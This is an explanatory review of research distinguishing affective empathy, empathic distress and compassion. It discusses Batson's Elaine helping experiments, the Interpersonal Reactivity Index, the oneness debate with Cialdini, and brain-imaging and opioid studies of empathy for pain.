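# Empathy, Empathic Distress and Compassion: How They Differ and Why It Matters

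## What empathy, empathic distress and compassion mean

Affective empathy, empathic distress and compassion are three emotional responses to another person's suffering. In affective empathy, a person feels some of what the sufferer feels. In empathic distress, the suffering upsets the onlooker, who wants to get away from it. Compassion is concern for the sufferer together with a wish to help. People, including many researchers, often call all three "empathy". Psychologists and neuroscientists who separate them claim that the three responses lead to different behaviour, involve different parts of the brain and carry different risks for people who face suffering at work every day.

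When a nurse changes the dressing on a man's burned hand and he winces, her own shoulders may tighten and her mood may sink without her noticing why. She might blame a bad night's sleep. This is emotional contagion. She has caught his feeling but does not know that it came from him, so her attention isn't especially on him, and she wants nothing in particular for him.

Or it may hurt her to watch, though she recognises that the pain is his and not hers. This is affective empathy. Her attention is on him and what he is going through, but she may not yet want to do anything about it, because a person can share a feeling without wanting anything.

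If she becomes so upset that all her attention is on her own feelings, she is in empathic distress. She wants the feeling to stop, so she may rush the dressing, look away, or find a reason to send a colleague instead.

With compassion, she feels concern for him, and perhaps warmth or sorrow, but these feelings need not resemble the stinging in his hand. She focuses on him and wants his pain to ease, so she may slow down or check whether he is due more painkillers.

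She may also work out what he is thinking. He flinched before she touched him, so he is probably dreading the next part and would like a warning. This is perspective-taking. She can do it without feeling anything, and knowing his thoughts doesn't commit her to being kind. The social psychologist Daniel Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, pointed out that a skilled chess player or negotiator takes an opponent's perspective to thwart the opponent.

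A real nurse could experience most of these within a minute. Some researchers think affective empathy can turn into either distress or compassion.

### The definitions

A philosopher and a neuroscientist, De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, proposed a narrow definition of empathy that brain researchers still use. It has four conditions:

1. The person is in an affective state, which is to say that she feels something.
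2. Her state is isomorphic to another person's, meaning that it has the same form as his.
3. Observing or imagining his state brought hers about.
4. She knows that he is the source of it.

Perspective-taking fails this test because it need not involve any feeling. Sympathy, their word for something close to compassion, fails because the feelings don't match: one can feel sorry for a jealous friend without being jealous. Emotional contagion fails because the person does not know where the feeling came from, as when a baby cries because other babies are crying. The four conditions don't restrict empathy to suffering, so sharing a friend's joy counts too.

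The matching condition is the least settled, because De Vignemont and Singer left open how close the match has to be. It might be enough that both feelings are unpleasant, or they might also have to agree in intensity and in their components. If any unpleasant feeling will do, a nurse who is merely anxious beside a man in pain meets the condition, and affective empathy becomes harder to distinguish from empathic distress.

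Empathic distress has no agreed test of this kind. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, describes it as an empathic response so intense that the distinction between self and other blurs. The other person's suffering becomes one's own burden, and one often wants to disengage. This description makes distress very similar to contagion. But the blurring seems unnecessary, since a nurse can know whose hand is burned and still want to leave the room. Klimecki and Singer (2015), in *Compassion*, describe distress without it, as an aversive, self-related experience with a motive to withdraw. Self-focus and the wish to escape are therefore safer criteria for empathic distress than a blurred distinction between self and other.

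Both reviews take their definition of compassion from the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jennifer Goetz (2007), who define it as the emotion of feeling concern for another's suffering and "desiring to enhance that individual's welfare". *Compassion*, a later and longer paper by Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010), defines it as the feeling that arises on witnessing suffering and that "motivates a subsequent desire to help".

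Both definitions of compassion include the wish to help, just as definitions of empathic distress usually include the wish to withdraw. Compassionate people therefore want to help by definition, but experiments can test whether people who report feeling compassion actually help, how much they will give up to do it, and whether the feeling is separate from distress.

It is less certain that compassion feels good than the definitions suggest. Goetz and colleagues describe a study in which Americans sorted 135 emotion words into groups. They most often grouped "compassion" with love, tenderness and caring, but grouped "sympathy" and "pity" more often with sadness. Goetz and colleagues also quote the emotion theorist Richard Lazarus, whose 1991 definition of compassion includes "feeling personal distress at the suffering of another". Goetz and colleagues argue that compassion is an emotion in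 its own right, distinct from distress, sadness and love, but this has to be shown with evidence rather than by definition.

### One word for several states

The word "empathy" causes the worst confusion. Batson spent decades testing whether empathy produces altruism, by which he meant a motive whose ultimate goal is another person's welfare. By "empathy" he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness for someone in need, which he also called empathic concern. Most of the brain researchers would call that compassion.

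In a 2009 online exchange with the primatologist Frans de Waal, Batson said he thought de Waal used "empathy" to mean feeling *as* another feels, whereas he himself used it to mean feeling *for* another. They also disagreed about how the two are related. As Batson read him, de Waal held that feeling for someone always has feeling as that person feels at its core. Batson doubted this and gave the example of an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings for us to share but for whom we still feel concern. This looks like a good counterexample to the claim that concern always requires a shared feeling. It leaves open whether sharing feelings helps to produce concern in ordinary cases, where the sufferer is conscious. De Waal himself commented that empathy is almost always both self-oriented and other-oriented.

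A 2005 experiment by Batson and three colleagues bears on this indirectly. Undergraduate women read a newspaper piece about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves but reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson takes this as a sign that concern for strangers grows out of parental care and does not depend on seeing the sufferer as similar to oneself. However, the experiment varied similarity and did not measure whether the women shared Kayla's pain.

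Because the two vocabularies use "empathy" differently, findings that agree can seem to contradict each other. Batson claimed that empathy produces altruism, while Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, reported that empathy either fails to predict helpful and cooperative behaviour or predicts less of it. Jordan and colleagues used "empathy" for feeling what you believe others feel, and they measured concern separately. Concern, which is what Batson meant by "empathy", did predict helping, consistent with his claim.

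The meaning of "empathic distress" has also changed. The developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman used it for the distress of a young child who cannot yet tell another person's distress from their own, which is closer to emotional contagion. The phrase "compassion fatigue", common in writing about nurses, raises the question of whether compassion itself tires people. The table gives rough equivalents for these terms.

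| Term | Other names for the same or a very similar state |
|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | emotion contagion |
| Affective empathy | "empathy" (De Vignemont and Singer; Jordan and colleagues); "feeling as" (Batson) |
| Empathic distress | personal distress |
| Compassion | empathic concern, and often simply "empathy" (Batson); sympathy (De Vignemont and Singer); concern (Jordan and colleagues) |
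| Perspective-taking | cognitive empathy; theory of mind; mentalizing (Singer) |

### The Interpersonal Reactivity Index

The scoring of questionnaires has the same problem. The most relevant one here is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. The psychologist Mark Davis developed it in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy* (1980) because earlier questionnaires combined thoughts and feelings into one score. People rate how well each of 28 statements describes them, from 0 to 4. The statements form four scales of seven. The empathic concern scale includes a statement about having tender feelings towards people who are worse off, and the perspective-taking scale includes one about imagining yourself in someone's place before criticising them. The fantasy scale includes one about getting caught up in the feelings of characters in a novel, and the personal distress scale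 includes one about falling apart on seeing someone in urgent need of help.

Davis chose the items using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. He then gave the final version to 579 men and 582 women, all psychology students in Texas, and the same four groups appeared. Empathic concern and personal distress were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.11 in men and 0.01 in women. People who took others' perspectives more tended to report more concern and somewhat less distress. This is decent early evidence that concern differs from whatever the personal distress scale measures.

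It is less clear that the personal distress scale measures empathic distress. Four of its seven items are about emergencies: going to pieces, feeling uneasy, coping well (scored in reverse) and losing control. Only two mention another person who is hurt or in need. The item about losing control in emergencies has the highest loading, 0.88 for men and 0.79 for women, while the item about staying calm when someone gets hurt has loadings of only −0.35 and −0.38. An earlier draft included a statement about being too uncomfortable around a depressed friend to talk to him, which is much closer to empathic distress as the nurse might feel it. That item loaded weakly, and Davis left it out of the final scale.

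As a result, the scale mostly measures composure under pressure. Someone who panics at a kitchen fire could score high even if nobody is hurt, while a paramedic who feels every patient's pain but stays calm would score low. The *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page from Eckerd College, where Davis later worked, describes the scale as measuring distress in response to others' extreme distress. But its sample item is about being scared by a tense emotional situation, which need not involve anyone suffering.

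The questionnaire also has no scale for affective empathy in the narrow sense of shared feeling. The fantasy items come closest, but they are about fiction. Researchers nonetheless use the questionnaire to measure "affective empathy". *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect*, for example, counts both personal distress and empathic concern as affective components of empathy. A finding about "affective empathy" from such a study may therefore concern panic or compassion, and provides little evidence about shared feeling. The two scales correlated at 0.33 in that study's sample of 259 people, so they are not always as separate as Davis found.

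All of this also relies on people describing their own general habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measuring Empathy* distinguishes such dispositional measures from situational ones, which are meant to capture a reaction to a particular event through immediate reports, facial expressions, heart rate or skin conductance, though these methods also have faults.

### What a brain scan can show

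Brain imaging seems to offer an alternative to self-report. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain work harder, extra blood flows there and brings more oxygen than the cells use. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, and the scanner detects this change. The signal peaks about five seconds after the neural activity, and each point in the image covers a few cubic millimetres containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers usually compare two conditions, such as watching a needle prick a hand and watching a cotton bud touch it. They call a region "active" if its signal differed between the conditions by more than chance would readily explain.

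That comparison starts with a situation and looks at the brain's response. Inferring a feeling from a brain response is much riskier, because one region takes part in many states. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex that responds when people see others in pain, also responds to disgusting smells. The nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in reward, is even harder to interpret. Preckel, Kanske and Singer (2018), in *On the interaction of social affect and cognition*, list it among the regions that compassion activates. Yet De Vignemont and Singer describe an experiment in which it became more active in men who watched an unfair opponent receive painful stimulation, and this activity was associated with a desire for revenge. Nobody could tell from activity there alone whether a man felt compassion for the person in pain or enjoyed watching.

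An example with invented numbers shows how much a brain region's selectivity matters when inferring compassion from its activity. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the moments when people feel compassion and in 60% of the moments when they feel something else, and the initial probability of compassion is 50%. Seeing the region active raises that probability only to about 57%. If the region were active in just 10% of the other moments, the same observation would raise it to about 89%. A study that examines only compassion cannot establish how selective a region is, because it doesn't measure how often the region is active when people feel something else.

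Overlap between two brain scans is also ambiguous. Feeling pain and watching someone else in pain both activate the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex, and many researchers have taken this as evidence that empathy involves sharing the other person's feeling. Zaki (2007) cautioned that the brain may still process one's own pain and another's differently. Each point in the image covers so many neurons that two different groups of cells could produce the same bright spot. Researchers therefore also ask people in the scanner what they feel, so these studies still rely partly on self-report.

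## The Elaine experiments: who helps when it is easy to leave

It is hard to tell from a questionnaire or a brain scan what a person wants when she sees someone suffer. Daniel Batson put people in situations where a selfish wish and an unselfish one would lead to different actions, and observed what they did.

Suppose the nurse changing the burned man's dressing feels only empathic distress. She can end her discomfort by easing his pain or by handing the job to a colleague, and she will probably choose whichever is easier. If she feels compassion, she wants him to be in less pain, and leaving won't achieve that. Making it easy to leave should therefore make distressed people much less likely to help, but have little effect on compassionate people.

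### Taking Elaine's place

Batson and four colleagues tested this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981) with 44 women taking introductory psychology at the University of Kansas. Each woman watched a videotape, which she believed was a live broadcast, of another student, Elaine, who pretended to receive electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. Elaine appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable. After two trials, she told the assistant that a horse had once thrown her onto an electric fence and that even mild shocks had affected her badly ever since. The assistant suggested that the observer might be willing to swap places, and the experimenter then asked the observer whether she would.

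If they refused, women in the easy-escape condition knew they could leave, while those in the difficult-escape condition knew they would have to watch eight more trials.

To influence what the women felt, the experimenters showed each of them a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the women saw answers that closely matched the ones they had given themselves weeks earlier, and the other half saw very different answers. Batson expected the women to feel mostly compassion if Elaine resembled them and mostly distress at watching her if she didn't.

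The table shows the share of women who agreed to take the shocks, along with the results of the paper's second experiment.

| Main feeling the experimenters aimed for | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: distress (Elaine dissimilar) | 18% (2 of 11) | 64% (7 of 11) |
| Experiment 1: compassion (Elaine similar) | 91% (10 of 11) | 82% (9 of 11) |
| Experiment 2: distress (placebo "causes" warmth) | 33% (4 of 12) | 75% (9 of 12) |
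| Experiment 2: compassion (placebo "causes" unease) | 83% (10 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |

When leaving was easy, 10 of the 11 women in the compassion group stayed to help, compared with 2 of the 11 in the distress group. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about 1 in 500 such experiments. In the distress group, 7 of 11 women helped when leaving was hard. This increase is less certain, because chance would produce a difference that large about 8 times in 100.

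The bigger weakness of Experiment 1 is the questionnaire. People may help someone who resembles them because they like her or expect to get on with her, and neither reason requires compassion. Batson's later work with "Kayla" also suggests that similarity doesn't produce compassion for strangers.

Experiment 2 avoided this problem with a placebo. Before watching Elaine, 48 women took a pill that they believed was a drug called Millentana. The experimenters told half of them that it would cause warmth and sensitivity as a side effect, and the other half that it would cause uneasiness. Watching Elaine would make most people feel some of both. A woman who expected warmth from the pill could attribute her tender feelings to the drug and see distress as her reaction to Elaine. A woman who expected unease could attribute her distress to the drug and conclude that she felt compassion for Elaine.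 All the women saw the same suffering, and the groups differed only in how they interpreted their feelings and how easily they could leave.

The distress group again helped much less when leaving was easy. In the compassion group, 10 of 12 people helped when leaving was easy and 7 of 12 when it was hard. Neither account predicts this, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in three.

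The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* counts six experiments by Batson's group that used this logic, with two kinds of need and two ways of making escape easy. In one of them, by Toi and Batson (1982), students heard an interview with Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident and was falling behind at college. Some students imagined how she felt as they listened, and others tried to stay objective. Escape was easy if Carol would be studying at home, and difficult if she was about to return to the student's class in a wheelchair. Only the students who had tried to stay objective helped much less when they expected never to see her.

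The one exception was a 1983 study in which Batson and colleagues told students that Elaine's shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of compassion tended to leave when they could. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they may have genuinely wanted to help but wanted more to avoid severe pain. That's fair, although a theory that can explain both staying and leaving is harder to refute. The exception also suggests roughly how strong the motive was, at least when the person in need was a stranger on a screen, since it was enough for students to accept mild shocks but not painful ones.

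### Leaving the room and still thinking about it

The test assumes that leaving ends the distress. It probably did for the women who felt little for Elaine. But those who felt a lot for her might have expected to think about her all evening. If so, leaving would not have been an easy escape, and taking the shocks might have been the easiest way to get some peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein with the idea behind this objection and notes that it is what common sense would predict when the sufferer is someone close, such as one's mother.

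This is a serious problem for the early experiments, because they varied only *physical* escape. Two later experiments also varied how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the victim. Participants who had been led to feel compassion still helped more than the others, even when psychological escape looked easy. It is hard to know how far people believe an experimenter who says they will soon stop thinking about something, so the objection may still partly apply in cases of strong attachment. But it no longer looks like a good explanation of why people help strangers in a laboratory.

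### Are distress and compassion separate feelings?

The escape test depends on distress and compassion being different feelings. *Distress and empathy* (Batson, Fultz and Schoenrade, 1987) reviewed studies in which people who had just met someone in need rated themselves on a list of adjectives. The ratings fell into separate groups, one including "alarmed", "upset", "worried" and "troubled", and another including "sympathetic", "compassionate", "tender" and "softhearted". Davis's questionnaire items also formed separate groups, but they measured people's general habits rather than what they felt at that moment. The two sets of feelings still tended to rise together, so most of the women in the Elaine experiments probably felt both and differed in which was stronger.

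Self-ratings are a problem here because most people want to think of themselves as sympathetic, and a student who has just agreed to take someone's electric shocks has a particular reason to describe herself as compassionate. The developmental psychologist Nancy Eisenberg therefore looked for signs that are harder to control. In the late 1980s, she and her colleagues showed children films while recording their heart rate. The children's hearts sped up during a frightening film and slowed during films meant to arouse sympathy. Skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with sweating, was also higher when people watched distressing films than when they watched films meant to evoke sympathy.

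In *Relation of Sympathy and Personal Distress to Prosocial Behavior* (1989), Eisenberg and colleagues linked these signs to helping. Adults and schoolchildren watched a video about a mother and children who had been in an accident. The adults could then offer their time to help the family, and the children could give up some of their recess. People whose hearts slowed during the video were more willing to help. Children whose faces showed distress helped less. What the children said they felt did not predict whether they helped, but among adults, reported sympathy and an expression of concerned attention both tended to go with offers of help.

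These findings are valuable because they don't rely on self-reports and come from a different research group using different methods. By themselves, though, they don't establish that a child felt compassion. The heart also slows when people attend closely to something outside themselves, so a child who was merely absorbed in the video might show the same pattern. The studies were also correlational, and a child who is easily upset may differ from other children in many ways that affect helping. Still, the findings match the Elaine results in linking attention to the sufferer with more helping and visible upset, at least in children, with less.

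### Disapproval, guilt and sadness

Batson wanted to show not only that distress and compassion differ, but also that compassion makes people want the other person's welfare for its own sake. Batson and Shaw (1991) call this the empathy-altruism hypothesis in *Evidence for Altruism*. If a man wants his neighbour to recover only so that the neighbour can go back to mowing their shared lawn, he wants the recovery merely as a means. The hypothesis allows compassionate people to have selfish motives too, as long as they also want the other's welfare for its own sake.

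People might help for selfish reasons other than relieving their own distress, such as avoiding disapproval. In the same year as the Elaine paper, Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) argued that social evaluation plays a role. If people expect others to judge them more harshly for ignoring someone they feel sorry for, compassion would increase helping for entirely selfish reasons.

Jim Fultz, Batson and others tested this in 1986 with notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet. Some students read the notes objectively, and others imagined how Janet felt. They then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. In the private version, the notes and the student's reply were in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. In the public version, the experimenter read both, and Janet would know if the student declined. Students who had imagined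 her feelings offered more time in both versions, so fear of looking bad doesn't seem to explain the extra help.

This is one of the few studies from the programme with a large modern replication. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, repeated it with 280 undergraduates and registered their predictions in advance. The central experimental result did not replicate, as neither the instruction to imagine the writer's feelings nor the privacy of the decision significantly changed how much time students offered. Students who reported feeling more compassion did volunteer more hours, and this held about equally whether or not others would know, but reported distress did not predict volunteering.

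The most likely reason for the mixed result is that the instruction raised reported compassion by only about a third of a point, which may be too little to affect behaviour much. If it had raised compassion substantially and still failed to increase helping, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis. The best evidence from the replication is a correlation, which has other possible explanations. For example, generous students might report more compassion and also volunteer more, without the compassion causing the volunteering. McCauley and colleagues call their results a partially successful replication, which seems about right.

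Guilt is harder to rule out than disapproval because people can feel it even when nobody is watching. In *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1988), Batson and colleagues addressed it by giving students excuses not to help, such as telling some that most of the people asked before them had said no. Someone who helps mainly to avoid feeling guilty should be less likely to help when given a good excuse. Students low in compassion did help less when they had an excuse, but those high in compassion went on helping.

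The last of the five studies tried to find out what students were thinking about as they decided whether to help. They named the ink colours of printed words, which people do more slowly when a word's meaning is already on their minds. Among students high in compassion, those who helped more were slower on words connected with the victim's need, but not on words about guilt or praise. The method is ingenious but indirect, since someone could think about a victim's need because ignoring it would make them feel guilty.

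The social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed a rival explanation that gave Batson more difficulty. Feeling for someone who is suffering makes people sad, and Cialdini argued that they help because helping cheers them up. This differs from the escape account because a woman who leaves Elaine's room is still sad, whereas helping may cheer her up.

*Empathy-Based Helping* (Cialdini and colleagues, 1987) tested whether compassionate people help in order to improve their own mood. In one experiment, some students received unexpected money or praise after they had watched the victim and before they could offer help. In another, students took a placebo and heard that it would temporarily freeze their mood, so that nothing they did could make them feel better. Compassionate students helped less under both treatments, as the mood explanation predicts. Helping also correlated more strongly with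 the sadness students reported than with the compassion they reported.

Surprise money and mood-freezing pills could distract people from the victim and so reduce compassion itself. In 1989, Batson and colleagues responded with a test in which some students expected to watch something soon that would put them in a good mood. If they helped only to relieve their sadness, they could have waited for that instead. Those high in compassion helped at about the same rate whether or not they expected the mood boost. David Schroeder, John Dovidio and others had tried the mood-freezing pill again in 1988, and their results mostly supported Batson.

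A 1990 experiment by Dovidio and colleagues is probably the cleanest of the group, because it doesn't rely on convincing participants that their mood can't change. It presented students with a young woman who had two problems. Those who had imagined her feelings about one problem became more willing to help with that problem in particular. Someone who only wanted to feel better should have been willing to help with either.

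Batson's group also tested whether compassionate people help for the pleasure of seeing someone recover. In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), some students expected to hear how the person they helped was doing, and others knew they wouldn't. If compassionate students were helping for that pleasure, they should have been less willing to help when they expected no news. They helped even without it, and two further experiments on who chose to hear updates also did not show the pattern this explanation predicts.

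### Oneness

By 1997 Cialdini accepted that Batson had largely won the argument over these alternatives, and he proposed a new one. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that the conditions that produce compassion also make people see more of themselves in the other person. If the boundary between self and other weakens, so does the distinction between selfish and selfless help.

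In their first study, 90 students each thought of a real person who was a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They imagined that this person had just lost their apartment, chose how much help they would give, from nothing to free accommodation for as long as needed, and then rated their feelings. To measure oneness, the researchers showed the students pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best represented the relationship. They also asked to what extent the students would use the word "we" to describe it.

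Both compassion and oneness predicted helping, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.76. When the researchers analysed both together with distress and sadness, oneness on its own accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and compassion for less than 0.5%. Two more studies, with 74 and 263 students, showed the same pattern for needs that ranged from finding a telephone to taking in orphaned children.

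The averages show why compassion predicted helping so poorly. Students offered good friends much more help than acquaintances (6.63 against 4.13 on a scale that gave more weight to more demanding help), but felt no more compassion for them (4.21 against 4.36). So something other than compassion explains why people do more for their friends. It may be a merging of selves, but it could also be the obligations friends have to each other or the favours they can expect in return. Students' choice of circles and use of the word "we" would reflect any of these. The students also gave up nothing, because they were only saying what they would do.

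Batson and colleagues replied in the same year with experiments that aroused compassion for a stranger and measured merging directly. Merging did not explain the extra help. In *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* (1997), Steven Neuberg, Cialdini and others answered that Batson had measured the alternatives poorly and had not ruled them all out at the same time. They argued that their new data and reanalyses linked costly help to oneness, and that compassion led to superficial help at most. The two sides never settled the dispute.

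It is also unclear whether oneness would make helping selfish. Cialdini and colleagues say that people don't confuse their bodies with anyone else's. A woman who offers to take Elaine's place therefore knows that the shocks will hurt her and that Elaine will get the relief. Even if she thinks of Elaine as part of herself in some sense, her offer looks very much like caring about Elaine.

### How much of this is established

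The difference in motive between distress and compassion is fairly well supported. It appears whether experimenters influence people's feelings through similarity, instructions or a placebo, and Eisenberg's measures of heart rate and facial expression also support it. Some of the better evidence comes from Batson's critics. In their first two oneness studies, compassion still predicted willingness to help after the researchers controlled for distress and sadness. In the third, it did so clearly for the telephone call but only marginally for the two more serious needs.

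The size of the difference is much less certain. The escape experiments were small and mostly used American students, and the 2024 replication repeated the experiment with Janet's notes, not the one with Elaine's shocks. A gap as large as 91% against 18%, found in groups of eleven, is likely to shrink in a larger sample. The painful-shock study also suggests that the effect depends heavily on how unpleasant helping is.

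The claim that compassion produces purely altruistic motives is weaker, and more experiments of the same kind may not establish it. Each experiment removes one selfish reason for helping and tests whether people still help. Cialdini and colleagues objected that different selfish motives could operate in different experiments, so ruling out guilt in one and sadness in another does not rule out selfishness as a whole. Batson's hypothesis has survived more of these tests than most psychologists would have predicted in 1981, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the list of possible selfish motives is open-ended, and researchers still dispute the role of oneness.

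The weaker claim matters more to someone who needs help. If the nurse stays with her patient because his pain would trouble her all night, or because she sees something of herself in him, philosophers may hesitate to call her an altruist, but she still changes his dressing with care. If she only wants to stop watching his pain, his care depends on whether a colleague is free to take over.

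## Brain responses to a loved one's pain

The Elaine experiments recorded what people did and how upset or sympathetic they said they felt, but didn't test whether anyone shared Elaine's pain. Tania Singer and five colleagues at University College London looked for signs of such sharing in the brain in their 2004 paper, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*.

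The researchers recruited 16 couples, assuming that partners would feel empathy for each other, and scanned each woman while her partner sat beside the scanner. Electrodes on the backs of their right hands delivered painful or painless stimulation to one or the other. A mirror let the woman see both hands, and coloured flashes on a screen signalled who would be stimulated and whether it would hurt. She could therefore tell from the colour that her partner was in pain, without needing to see him wince.

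Some regions responded both to the woman's own pain and to the signal that her partner was in pain: the anterior insula on both sides, the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Others responded only to her own pain: the posterior insula and the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex, the sensorimotor cortex, and a part of the anterior cingulate further back.

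Pain researchers distinguish the sensory side of pain (where it is and how strong) from the affective side (how unpleasant it is). The two can vary separately. Innovations Report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*, a repost of the university's press release, gives the examples of a badly injured car crash victim who hardly feels any pain and a slight scratch that burns if you expect it to infect you with a disease. The regions that responded only to the women's own pain mostly handle the sensory side. Singer and her colleagues concluded that empathy for pain involves only the affective side.

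Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires also had stronger responses to their partner's pain in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate. This is weaker support for shared feeling than it seems, because one of the questionnaires, Davis's empathic concern scale, is closer to a measure of compassion. The sample also had only 16 people, so with an observed correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

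### The shared-network account

The theory behind the experiment came partly from work on monkeys. Some cells in a macaque's brain, called mirror neurons, fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees an experimenter perform the same action. Researchers extended this idea to feelings with the shared-network account, which holds that people understand another person's emotion by activating the networks that process the same emotion in themselves. According to Singer, there is therefore no single empathy network, because the regions involved depend on which emotion people share. Early studies of disgust, touch, and pleasant and unpleasant tastes found overlaps between the networks involved in people's own experiences and those involved in understanding other people's.

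Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, later confirmed the basic finding about pain from the 2004 study, which tested only 16 women and used one set of coloured flashes. They identified a core empathy-for-pain network in the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex (which some researchers call the dorsal anterior cingulate). This network responds whether the sufferer is in the room, on video, in a story or only imagined.

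It is less clear what the network does. Timmers, Park and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* that a similar network responds when people empathise with unpleasant states other than pain. This would be a little surprising if each emotion had its own circuitry, so the network may respond to something more general, such as unpleasantness or the sense that something urgent is happening.

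*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes earlier studies of patients born unable to feel pain. Their insula and cingulate still responded to scenes of other people in pain, so they can't have been reactivating a memory of their own pain. However, they also used additional prefrontal regions and may have reached the same response through a more deliberate process.

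### Does the overlap mean a shared feeling?

An ordinary brain map can make two different responses look the same. Suppose an area contains two points. Feeling pain raises the signal by 2 at the first point and not at all at the second, while seeing someone else's pain does the reverse. The average rise is 1 in both cases, so a map that averages the points shows the same bright spot.

Pattern analysis avoids this problem by multiplying the activity at each point by that point's own weight and adding up the results. With weights of 1 and 0 in the example, felt pain scores 2 and observed pain scores 0.

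*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) used this method with 28 people. In one part of the experiment, participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or foot. In the other, they looked at photographs of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies. They rated the intensity of the pain each time.

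The team already had a pattern of brain activity that tracks physical pain, the Neurologic Pain Signature. It scored the strongest heat above the weakest in all 28 people, but it scored photographs of the worst injuries above those of the mildest in only 32% of people (chance is 50%). The team then trained a second pattern on the photographs, always testing it on someone whose data had not been used in training. The second pattern ranked the photographs correctly in everyone but did no better than chance with the heat. It relied mainly on regions involved in thinking about other people's minds.

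Krishnan and colleagues found the usual overlap between felt and observed pain in the anterior insula and the cingulate when they made standard maps of brain activity. But within those regions, patterns trained on one kind of pain could not predict the intensity of the other. They inferred that the overlap is not specific to pain. It could reflect attention, arousal or general unpleasantness, and they note that these two regions are among the most frequently active in thousands of brain-imaging studies on all topics.

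This is good evidence against the idea that observing pain recreates one's own pain in a weaker form, but the experiment has limitations. The people in the photographs were strangers to the participants and were not present, and heat on the skin differs from a picture of an injury in many ways besides whose pain it is. Patterns confined to the cingulate also failed to distinguish strong from mild observed pain, so their failure to transfer between observed and felt pain isn't very informative. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise their method for finding shared patterns.

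### Dulling one's own pain

Scans can only show that two responses look alike. Researchers can also change people's own pain and see whether their empathy changes with it. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues did this with a placebo painkiller in their 2015 study, *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*.

Researchers scanned 102 people, about half of whom had taken an inactive pill that they believed was a powerful painkiller. Everyone received electric shocks and also watched another person in the scanner room receive them. The placebo group knew that the other person's pain was unchanged, but they rated both their own pain and the other person's as milder than the control group did, and found watching the other person's shocks less unpleasant. Their empathy-for-pain network also responded less to both, with effect sizes of 0.46 for their own shocks and 0.40 for the other person's. (An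 effect size of 1 means that two averages differ by one standard deviation.) The result for the other person's shocks only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Placebo painkillers work partly through the body's own opioids. In a second experiment, 50 people took the placebo painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect on their own pain and also raised their ratings of the other person's pain.

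These experiments are the best evidence for a real connection between felt pain and empathy, but they don't quite establish that the connection is a shared feeling. Someone whose own shock felt mild might reason that the other person's shock was mild too, and so be less bothered by it. Naltrexone wouldn't rule this out, because it would make their own shock hurt more and so raise their estimate of the other person's pain.

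In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove such beliefs. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's signal. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain and empathy. Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else being shocked.

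The table gives the effect sizes from all three experiments. Negative numbers mean that the treatment lowered the rating. The last column compares the same people across two sessions, so its sizes are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Rating | Placebo painkiller against no treatment (Rütgen and colleagues) | Naltrexone added to placebo painkiller (Rütgen and colleagues) | Naltrexone alone (Braunstein and colleagues) |
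|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −0.79 | +0.62 | −0.43 |
| Other person's pain | −0.52 | +0.70 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Unpleasantness of watching | −0.44 | +0.63 | −0.36 |

Braunstein and colleagues rightly emphasise that own pain and empathic unpleasantness changed together, though not in the expected direction. But a drug that made people generally less reactive would have the same result. The team argues against this explanation because ratings of the other person's pain did not fall significantly. With 35 people, though, drops of 0.21 and 0.36 are too close to treat as different outcomes. A technical fault also made the scans unusable, so nobody knows what happened in the brain network.

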